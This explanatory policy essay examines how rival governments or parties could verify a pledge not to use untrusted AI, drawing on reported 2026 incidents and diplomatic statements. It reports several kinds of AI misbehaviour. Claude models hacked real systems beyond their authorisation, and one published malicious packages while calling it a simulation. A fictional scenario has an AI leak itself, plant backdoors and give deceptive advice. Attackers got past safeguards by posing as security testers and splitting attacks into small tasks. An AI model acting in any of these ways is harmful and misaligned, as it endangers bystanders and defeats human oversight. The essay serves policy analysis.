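# Verifying that a rival faction is not secretly using untrusted AI

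## What has to be verified, and why it is difficult

In arms control, verification means finding out whether a rival is keeping a promise. Most promises that governments have tried to verify concern objects, such as missiles, warheads or stocks of nerve gas. With AI, rivals might also make promises about where they get help. Each might promise not to use an *untrusted AI*, a system that there is reason to suspect of pursuing goals its users did not choose. That promise is a *pledge*, and *covert assistance* is help that one side takes from an untrusted AI and hides from the other. The rivals, or factions, could be states, intelligence agencies, armed groups, companies or political parties. The United States and China have both made a small start by publicly stating that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

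### Two governments in a crisis

Suppose governments A and B are in a crisis that could turn into a war. Each can run a capable AI model that evaluators, the specialists who test such systems, suspect of having its own goals but cannot prove does. A and B have pledged not to use these models for intelligence, cyber operations or war planning. They may still use these models for other work, such as translation or hospital scheduling, and may still use AI that the evaluators trust.

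B is tempted to cheat whether or not it thinks A is keeping the pledge. If A is keeping it, cheating could give B a better reading of A's intentions, quicker ways into A's networks, or a plan that A's staff would not anticipate. If A is already cheating, B falls behind by staying honest. The strength of the temptation depends largely on the chance of getting caught.

A recent American case suggests how hard it is to stop using a useful model, although it involved no pledge to a rival and no suspicion of misalignment. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hours later,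 US Central Command was using Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during strikes on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Intelligence and war planning are two of the three uses that A and B have renounced.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had by then alarmed its leadership by saying it was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". He also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model", and Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* records his complaint about a "different policy preference" built into Claude, while the military was still using it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on September 11 that the department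 was still finishing its move away from Anthropic. Two weeks later, a court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A government that openly wanted to stop using a company's models thus needed more than six months to do so. If A and B had built their models as deeply into their systems, a pledge that took effect overnight would put both in breach before either had decided to cheat.

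A faction that uses untrusted AI endangers itself as well as its rival. A model needs to read the war plans to help plan a war, and it needs tools and credentials to help break into networks. Its advice also shapes what its users do next. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) depicts this process in a fictional scenario set in 2027. The United States shuts down Agent-4, a model whose long-term goals conflict with those of its makers. Agent-4 leaks its own files onto the internet and writes to leaders in several dozen countries. It concedes that they should not fully trust it, but argues that they should trust Washington less. It promises them a full view of its activities and the power to switch it off, and warns that countries that decline will fall behind those that accept.

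In a story written to explore one possible future, more than a dozen governments start by giving an AI called Agent-4 low-stakes tasks. As tension rises, many let it control the targeting of drone swarms and cruise missiles. Where governments hold back, Agent-4 plants backdoors in any military software it can reach, and it gives those that ask for advice counsel that subtly works against them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped to shape the story, found the pace of events "a bit too fast". But a frightened government could move from small tasks to large ones with any model that has been helpful so far, even if it isn't superhuman.

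Leaders may also misjudge the AI they are using. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how small groups could seize power, considers plotters who unwittingly rely on a deceptively misaligned model, one that hides its real aims. Their coup might succeed for a while, until the model takes power for itself. Forethought thinks it less likely that anyone would use an obviously misaligned model in a coup. A and B fall in between, because there is recorded suspicion about them but no proof. A minister who wants the advantage they offer can probably find an adviser who thinks the evaluators are too cautious.

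A government that did cheat would want to hide it. Once A knows, it can change its plans, retaliate or start using its own model, and B loses its edge. B would also want to avoid penalties. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Washington threatens any government it finds hosting Agent-4 with public condemnation, the expulsion of its diplomats and trade restrictions. It also offers computing power to countries that let inspectors search their data centres for the model's "fingerprint", a signature that would identify it while it runs. Over a dozen countries refuse. The scenario describes the reliability of such fingerprints, against a model that tries to defeat them, as highly uncertain. The AI may have its own reasons to conceal the arrangement, as Agent-4 does, in which case both B and the AI would be hiding it from A.

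### Whether the distrust is reasonable

A pledge like this is useful only if the suspicion behind it has some basis. The most detailed public evidence for that suspicion is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic's September 2026 study of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outsiders' real computer systems. All four began as "capture the flag" exercises, hacking tests in which the model must retrieve a secret from a target machine. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

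The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Once online, it failed to find a way to pay for a phone number, then used a disposable email address to register with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

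Anthropic tested that explanation by re-running the model from chosen points in the record with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when shown the same outputs without the preceding context. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had pursued the task recklessly and had shown biased reasoning, reading evidence in whatever way justified continuing. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target.

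These findings support a narrower distrust than the one in the example. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The models pursued the goal the testers had set, but used means that nobody had authorised. The four incidents don't settle whether some model has goals of its own. The narrower fault is still serious for a government in a crisis, because a model that misidentifies a bystander's network as fictional and attacks it could start a war even if the model has no goals of its own.

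The problem appears to extend across several models and tests. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during separate tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges the incident. OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment.

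These incidents also show that a developer can misread or miss problems in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, was the company's first account and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment withdrew that reading because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a batch of records, and an incident from January surfaced only in August. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, then found nothing else as severe. Anthropic had its own records and good reason to look, whereas A would be trying to judge B's conduct without B's transcripts and against B's wishes.

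### Whose side the AI would take

B's temptation rests on the assumption that the untrusted AI would help B, at least during the crisis. Researchers disagree about this, and debated it in July 2025 in the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), where they mostly considered systems far more capable than humans.

Lukas Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, to join forces, overthrow humanity and share the gains. Tom Davidson asked why they would not side with some human group instead. He argued that a single AI could betray the others to the humans, and that humans can make believable offers because they have legal institutions to back them, whereas an AI that plans to lie and break the law gives other AIs little reason to trust its promises. Finnveden agreed that collusion was not certain, but he doubted that humans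 would offer enough. He also thought that once AIs passed some level of capability, humans could no longer judge which one was telling the truth about the others. Davidson replied that a deal does not need all of humanity, "just a few people". Thane Ruthenis thought any such deal worthless because humans could neither enforce nor check it, and the superintelligence would turn on them once they were no longer useful.

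None of them had experimental evidence, and the answer may differ between today's models and the ones they were imagining. The answer changes what the pledge is for. If Finnveden is right, the worst outcome for A and B is that both cheat, because each will have let an ally of the other's AI into its headquarters. That would give them a common interest in checking each other. If Davidson is right, a faction that cheats might get the help it wanted, which makes cheating more attractive and gives A more reason to fear it. Even if Ruthenis is right, some temptation remains, because a betrayal after the war may seem distant to a government afraid of losing the war this month.

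### What a verifier has to establish

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), follows United Nations bodies in defining verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. This judgement can be sound without being certain. Computer scientists use the same word for a different task, checking that software behaves as expected.

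Verification draws on two narrower tasks. *Detection* means establishing that an operation used AI, and *attribution* means establishing who directed it and, where possible, which AI model it used. Suppose A finds intruders in the computers that run its power grid. A may detect the use of AI from the speed and pattern of the intrusion, but that alone doesn't implicate B, since a criminal gang could have done it. If A traces the operation to B, it still has to establish which model B used, because using a trusted one would not break the pledge. B could also break the pledge without any intrusion, by having the forbidden model draft its war plan, which would leave A with no operation to examine.

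Mittelsteadt quotes a standard for how good verification has to be from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Nitze held that if the other side oversteps a treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the verifier should detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". This standard tolerates small breaches. A needs to catch the model choosing targets, but not a clerk in B's intelligence service using it to summarise a newspaper.

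A verifier has to detect covert AI advice much sooner than a banned missile. A missile takes long enough to build, test and deploy that a verifier who notices late may still have time to respond, whereas advice is useful as soon as somebody acts on it. If B's model plans a surprise attack on Monday and B launches it on Thursday, proof that reaches A a year later may justify punishment, but it cannot undo the advantage B gained. Mittelsteadt allows for an easier aim, deterrence, because a verification method can reduce harm merely by leaving a would-be cheat without "certainty about the likelihood of discovery". Deterrence may often be the most that A can hope for against covert assistance.

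### Why use is harder to see than development

Training a leading AI model ties up large numbers of specialised chips for months, in buildings that use a lot of electricity and depend on outside suppliers. Running the finished model (*inference*) can be a small job by comparison, though how small depends on the model and the task. In the incidents in Anthropic's assessment, each run used a single copy of Claude working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. That was enough to get into real organisations' systems, yet such a run would not stand out in satellite images.

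Secret use would not stand out much from inside the data centre either. B may lawfully run a model to schedule hospital appointments, and could ask the same model, on the same chips, for a war plan. Only the text going in and coming out would differ. Training is easier to prevent. In the AI Futures Project scenario, inspectors make it impossible by cutting the high-speed cables between chips, while ordinary use of AI carries on. A finished model is also a set of files, and anyone who has copied them can run the model elsewhere. So even if everybody obeyed a ban on developing new models, B could still use the existing ones.

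Mittelsteadt names three obstacles to inspecting military AI: the software is too complex for expert readers to understand, it runs invisibly, and its owners have strong reasons for secrecy. He was writing mainly about machines such as drones, which an inspector can at least take apart to look for an AI and the functions it could control. When the AI only gives advice, an officer can read its plan, retype it and sign it, and the filed document will look like the staff's own work. Detecting AI at B's headquarters also isn't enough for A, because the headquarters may be full of AI that the pledge permits.

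Mittelsteadt assumes that a determined and well-funded cheat will find ways to deceive inspectors. Even if B is honest, it will have trouble proving it, because the records that could best clear it are its intelligence reports, cyber tools and draft plans for a war with A. B can hardly hand those to A during a crisis to prove that people wrote them.

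## Writing a pledge whose breach can be recognised

A can judge B's conduct only against the words B agreed to. If B promised to use military AI responsibly, nothing A could find in B's headquarters would settle whether B had kept its word. A promise to run no copy of a certain model on its general staff's computers can be checked, because a single file on one of them would show a breach. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how broad goals for AI can become "concrete, checkable claims" like this one. To write such a pledge, A and B need to decide which systems it bars and for which tasks, how much help counts as a breach, and whom it binds.

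### Which systems

A ban on all AI would be the easiest to judge, because any AI that A found in use would prove a breach. But it would be nearly impossible to keep. Translation tools, spam filters and search engines all use AI, so both governments would be in breach immediately. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence policy institute, calls AI a general-purpose capability and argues that the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control does not suit it. A total ban could still work for a very limited system, such as the network that carries nuclear launch orders, where few programs run and each has a known purpose.

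A and B could instead name the model that worries them. A breach would then have specific evidence: the model's files on B's machines, B's account with the company that runs it, or that company's logs. But B could get around the pledge by renaming the model, retraining it slightly or moving to the next version. For example, a pledge that named only Mythos 5 would leave B free to use Mythos 5.1, which still misbehaved in Anthropic's simulated replication, though less often.

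The pledge could bar any model that fails an agreed test. This bases the ban on the reason for the distrust and covers models that don't exist yet, but it gives A more to prove, since A must show both which model B used and that the model failed. The pledge would have to specify who runs the test, what counts as a pass and which version of the model the result covers. It should also bar untested models, or B could keep its best model away from the testers.

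The United States and China have announced no common test. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models". Exchanging methods falls well short of accepting each other's results. If A and B did accept each other's results, the most workable pledge would probably be a list of barred models that the testers keep up to date, plus a rule against untested ones. A would then only have to check the model it found against the list.

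*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training. The limits are set in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and verified by tracking AI chips. Inspectors can check these limits without judging a model's behaviour, but B would still be free to use existing models.

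### Which tasks

A and B have renounced untrusted AI for intelligence, cyber operations and war planning. If B breaks into A's machines, A may find evidence of the operation there, but evidence of intelligence work and war planning mostly stays inside B's buildings.

The lines between tasks are also blurred. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, by the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026), lists military uses of AI from intelligence analysis and targeting recommendations to routine "back office" work. Scheduling fuel deliveries near the border is office work, but the army could use a model's schedule to time an attack. If the pledge defines tasks by their purpose, as the 2015 US-China pledge against hacking for commercial advantage did, A has to prove what B's officials intended.

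A task is easier to define by where it happens. B could promise that no barred model will run on, or exchange data with, the named networks of the general staff, the cyber command and the intelligence analysts. This promise is narrower than one covering the task everywhere, which A couldn't check, but A could sometimes check this one because an inspector can look for a connection without having to establish its purpose. But a planner could still use a computer in another building, outside those networks.

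### How much help

A breach is easier to prove if the pledge bans any use of the model, because the proof might be as little as one query in a log. Paul Nitze's standard tolerates breaches too small to matter, which could be a reason to ban only "significant" help. But to prove that help was significant, A would have to know what B's staff would have written without the model, and even B may not know that. A ban on any use would also cover a clerk who has the model summarise a newspaper, but A and B can keep the strict definition and set smaller penalties for trivial uses. For example, a trivial query might oblige B to explain itself within a week, while giving the model access to attack plans would release A from the pledge.

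A pledge that only limits hours or queries is a weak compromise, because the amount of use is a poor guide to harm. The runs in Anthropic's incidents were short, and each used a single copy of Claude.

### Who has to keep it

B could let others use the model and then take the results. A contractor could run the model and deliver a finished report. An ally that had not signed the pledge could pass on an intelligence assessment without mentioning how it was made. A criminal gang could use the model to break into A's power grid and then sell B the access.

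The pledge can cover all of them by making B responsible for anyone it pays, directs or knowingly takes results from. Contracts and payments would show a breach through the contractor, and messages or orders would show one through the gang. "Knowingly" is the hardest part to prove, because A would have to show what B understood about its ally's methods. B could instead promise to obtain a signed statement from every supplier and ally about the AI used in their work, so that a missing statement would be a breach regardless of what B knew.

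Washington and Beijing have found it easier to discuss restraining third parties. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 they were planning a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. A proposal from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, also suggests that preventing misuse by such actors offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Companies build and run most of these models, but the alert system the two governments were discussing lacked private-sector involvement, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

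An AI may also act without anyone's orders. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If a model belonging to B's contractor did the same in A's network, the two governments could argue for months about whether B had "used" it. They could agree in advance that any such intrusion is a breach unless B reports it before A complains. This would give B a reason to report intrusions quickly.

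### Distilled models, old code and repeated advice

Developers often train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a process called distillation. B might distil a barred model into a new one, then present the new one as trustworthy. A would have reason to worry, because distillation can pass on a model's habits as well as its skills.

A ban on every descendant of a barred model is hard to verify because ancestry is hard to prove. In September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. A and B would avoid most disputes of this kind by treating a distilled model as a new one, which B may not use until it passes the test. A would then not need to know how the model was trained. However, a fault could change form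 in the new model, and a test designed to catch it in the old one could miss it.

Code that the AI wrote before the pledge is hard to date. If A finds such code in its power grid a year later, the code shows that B used the model, but not when. B could settle the date with a *hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from it. On the day the pledge takes effect, B would deposit hashes of all its existing cyber tools with a neutral state. If a tool matches a deposited hash, it is older than the pledge, which clears B. A tool that doesn't match proves little, since B's programmers may have written or altered it themselves. The deposit also does nothing about backdoors that the model may have left in the old code, which B would have to find for its own sake.

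An officer could also consult the barred model at home, remember its plan and propose it at a meeting the next morning. No inspector at the meeting could tell where the plan came from. The pledge should therefore forbid asking the model for advice, or having somebody else ask, but not repeating the advice. Asking may leave a record on a phone, in an account or in a company's logs, while repeating the advice at a meeting leaves none. This wording also avoids penalising an officer who remembers advice from before the pledge.

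### What Washington and Beijing have said

The public statements of the United States and China leave almost all of these choices open. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Asia Financial reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the nuclear point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

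The American readout describes no way of checking compliance. It affirms a need without promising any particular act, and it covers only one decision. A president who asked a model whether incoming missiles were real, believed the answer and then personally ordered a launch would not have breached it. Still, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there may be more room for agreement on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. Such an agreement may also be easier to word, because a launch involves few people and networks.

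In September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (IANS, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the same two agreements but used "AI" throughout. The White House said that both sides had agreed to the new term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If "SI" covers only the most advanced systems, the American text is narrower than the Chinese one. The Chinese readout, which Lonergan quotes, added that "AI must be kept under human control".

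These agreements included no verification either. A could in principle check whether B keeps a duty to report incidents, since A might later discover an intrusion that B hadn't reported. But as EconoTimes notes, the public statements don't specify what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Without a threshold for reporting, neither side can show that the other wrongly stayed silent.

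The statement closest to the pledge between A and B came after Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the public learned of it mainly through Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) records three versions he gave in one television interview. The first was that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The second was that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The third, which he said both governments accept, was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision, including where a patrol boat refuels. The other two cover only major ones, and the third may cover only the launch.

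China's account is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions. Trump told NBC that the leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). None of these accounts mentions checking. The two governments have used the same words to mean different things before. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares their accounts of the May summit and finds that both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

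Even the broadest of Bessent's versions would permit what A fears most. If B's minister reads a war plan from an untrusted model and signs it, a human has been involved. The statements on human control all concern who makes the decision, so they don't cover who gives the advice, which is the subject of the pledge between A and B.

### One statement redrafted

Bessent's last version is the easiest to turn into something that A could check. A redraft might read:

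> Each party will launch a missile, an air strike or a disruptive cyber operation against another state only after a named officer has approved it in writing. The approval will record the time, the target and every AI system that contributed to the plan. No untested system or system on the agreed list of barred models may contribute. Each party will deposit a hash of the approval with a neutral state before the launch. If the other party challenges an operation within a year, the neutral state's inspectors will read the approval within ten days and check it against the hash.

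The pledge now lists acts instead of referring to a "major military operation", and requires a signed, timestamped approval instead of "a human being involved". An approval that is missing, late or doesn't match its hash is itself a breach, so A can sometimes prove a breach without learning what happened in B's headquarters. B could deposit a hash every day, whether or not it had approved anything, so that a deposit wouldn't warn anyone of an attack.

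Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In the redraft, the inspectors would supply the oversight and the hash would be a simple kind of proof. An infrastructure check would examine the computers themselves, for instance to see whether a barred model had run on them. The redraft leaves that out, so it relies on the officer to list the AI systems honestly. An officer who retypes the model's plan and omits its name would pass, unless inspectors caught the lie using methods like those discussed later. B would probably also refuse the clause on cyber operations, because answering a challenge would mean admitting that a secret operation was its own.

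### What an unchecked promise can still do

Lonergan accepts that the September agreements have no verification or enforcement, but argues that arms control is the wrong standard for them. She proposes judging them as *confidence-building measures*, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War to reduce the risk that an accident or misreading would start a war neither side wanted. The United States and China share some of that worry. In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

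Her argument fits one danger to A and B well. If a misconfigured test of B's sends a model into A's networks, a quick call could stop A from treating it as the start of a war. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two sides only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Sun suggested designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* goes further, proposing consultation and review after each incident, modelled on an existing US-China forum on military safety at sea. A line is only useful if someone answers it, though. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

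Confidence-building does little about deliberate cheating. If B's untrusted model breaks into A's grid on B's orders, B can call A and blame a faulty test, and A cannot tell whether that is true. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", warns that a party can stay in a treaty and appear compliant while it carries on in secret. It attributes this to the difficulty of verification and how little a party loses by defecting, and holds that both problems are severe for AI. It disagrees with Lonergan less than its subtitle suggests, since the measures she defends are non-binding. Under either approach, A and B could keep talking, but A would gain no reason to believe that B has stopped using the model. The talks could still produce something that verification needs, such as a shared definition of an incident or an agreed test.

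### A promise between domestic rivals

Political parties can check each other more easily when a pledge covers what they publish. In April 2024 Europe's political parties signed a code of conduct for that year's European Parliament elections, promising, among other things, to label campaign material made with AI. The research group AI Forensics then examined what French parties posted during the European and national campaigns, and in *Artificial Elections* (2024) it reported dozens of unlabelled AI-generated images. It needed no inspectors, leaks or cooperation from the parties, because the posts were public.

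The wording still left room for dispute. The signatories were European umbrella parties, but national parties run the campaigns and post the pictures, so an unlabelled image did not automatically put a signatory in breach. Someone also has to judge whether a picture came from an AI, which gets harder as the pictures improve. And the promise to label applied only to what voters could see, so it would not have covered a party that asked a chatbot which fears to play on and then had its own staff write and illustrate the posts.

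## Evidence from AI companies, insiders and captured records

AI companies keep *provider logs*, which record what customers asked and what the model answered. If the customer used an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, the logs also contain the commands it ran. A log can therefore show which model B's people used and for what, which A could hardly learn from outside. For example, if a political party asks a chatbot which fears to play on, nobody can tell from its posters, but the company that runs the chatbot has the conversation. It also has the conversations of spies and war planners who use its model. Similar records build up on the user's own machine, where somebody may find or steal them, and the people who do the work may reveal what they did.

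### How a company ties an account to a government

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so users there get access through VPNs, foreign phone numbers and resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company had disrupted since December 2025, describes how its investigators identified some of these users anyway. Often the users revealed who they were. The people behind three Iranian accounts hid their location but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, and some of their documents had their institutions' branding in the footers. The investigators then checked their identities against public sources. In other cases the lead came from outside the company, as when a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner exposed an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in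 the Central African Republic.

The investigators had high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one influence campaign, but only low confidence that a person who used Claude to recruit informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of the agency itself. The distinction between contractor and agency would matter less under a pledge that makes B responsible for everyone it pays.

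One case comes close to what A would want to catch. A researcher in China used Claude to build software for suppressing an opponent's radars and air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, Patriot missile batteries and major air bases. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. An American company obtained some evidence of war planning because the planner was using its model. The researcher had also connected the software to a second model on an internal network, but Anthropic had no logs of that model.

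### GTG-1002 and its critics

The best-known case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group that it believes with high confidence worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company noticed the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

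The operators told Claude that it was helping with defensive security tests, and split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign, according to the shorter web version of Anthropic's report.

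Anthropic inferred the 80-90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At its peak Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. (The web version of the report first gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that the full report applies the figure to "tactical operations", while the web version applies it to the whole campaign. The AI's share of each could differ a lot, because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. If the operators had spent weeks preparing on their own machines, that work would not appear in the logs, and the AI's share of the whole campaign would be smaller.

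Many security specialists were unconvinced. Several quoted by The Stack complained that the report contained no *indicators of compromise*, the internet addresses, file fingerprints and similar details that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would do away with open-source models. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see the logs and doubted that Claude would comply with attackers' requests so much more readily than with his own. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought the operation looked like a mix of human and machine work. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, also suspected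 exaggeration but said some details "ring true", such as the small number of successful break-ins.

Much of this argument is about how independently Claude worked, which would not matter under a pledge that bans any use. The core of the story is fairly credible. Anthropic admitted that Claude had invented findings and claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which the company had little reason to make up about its own product. Independent investigators have since recovered records of other attacks in which Claude did most of the hacking. The objection about missing evidence is much stronger for China's role, because Anthropic did not publish its reasons for blaming the Chinese state and outsiders have to take its word. China's foreign ministry replied that the country does not support hacking.

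### A Russian case and 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 report gave outsiders more evidence. Its main espionage case is GTG-20006, which the company connects to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator was a Russian speaker who went by "JackPoterz". The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built.

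The group's agents watched for signs that security products had recognised its malware. When one did, they rewrote the malware and tested it until nothing flagged it. The human operators chose the targets and otherwise mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

This time Anthropic named the malware and published indicators of compromise. It also cited a July 2026 Microsoft report on one of the group's methods, tampering with hotel Wi-Fi to send guests malware. A sceptic can compare parts of the account with what victims and other companies found. That could confirm the intrusions and perhaps the Russian connection, but it could not easily confirm that the group used Claude, because the best evidence for that is still in Anthropic's logs.

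Individual cases don't show how typical they are. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each user's activity with the model using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together ratings of the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of users who scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

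The most useful finding for a verifier is that most of the AI's help came at a stage of the attack when the victim had nothing to examine. About 69% of the 832 users had it develop tools such as malware, while only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. If B's hackers work the same way, A could search its own networks thoroughly and still miss most of what the model did for them.

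The study can't show how common state use is, though. Guru and colleagues chose accounts they had enough detail on from a larger number the company had caught, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The study also leaves out users who were never caught. A also can't tell a government from a gang by the quality of the work. Anthropic's September report concluded that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI gives lone attackers abilities that once required a team.

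### Files captured from attackers

Agents also leave records on the computer where they run. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who copied Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner discovered him, downloaded his whole working directory and passed it to the research group OALABS. The directory held more than 1,000 sessions, with the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. The sessions documented break-ins at 14 or more companies. The attacker often typed little more than "recon this" and left Claude to find the weaknesses, write the code and collect the data.

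He had also asked Claude to improve his résumé, which gave his full name and education, and had confirmed his home internet address while investigating a possible break-in on one of his machines. OALABS concluded that he was a young man in Addis Ababa. Anthropic's logs alone might have pointed to somebody else, because the copy of Claude he was using had belonged to a software developer and he had apparently stolen others.

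Captured files can also overturn what experts conclude from an attack tool. Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, first judged that a team had probably spent months on VoidLink, a sophisticated piece of Linux malware. It then found the developer's own files in a server directory that anyone could open, and reported that one person had written VoidLink with TRAE SOLO, an AI coding assistant (Check Point Research, 2026). The assistant had automatically saved key parts of its instructions in helper files, which the developer seems to have copied to the server along with the code.

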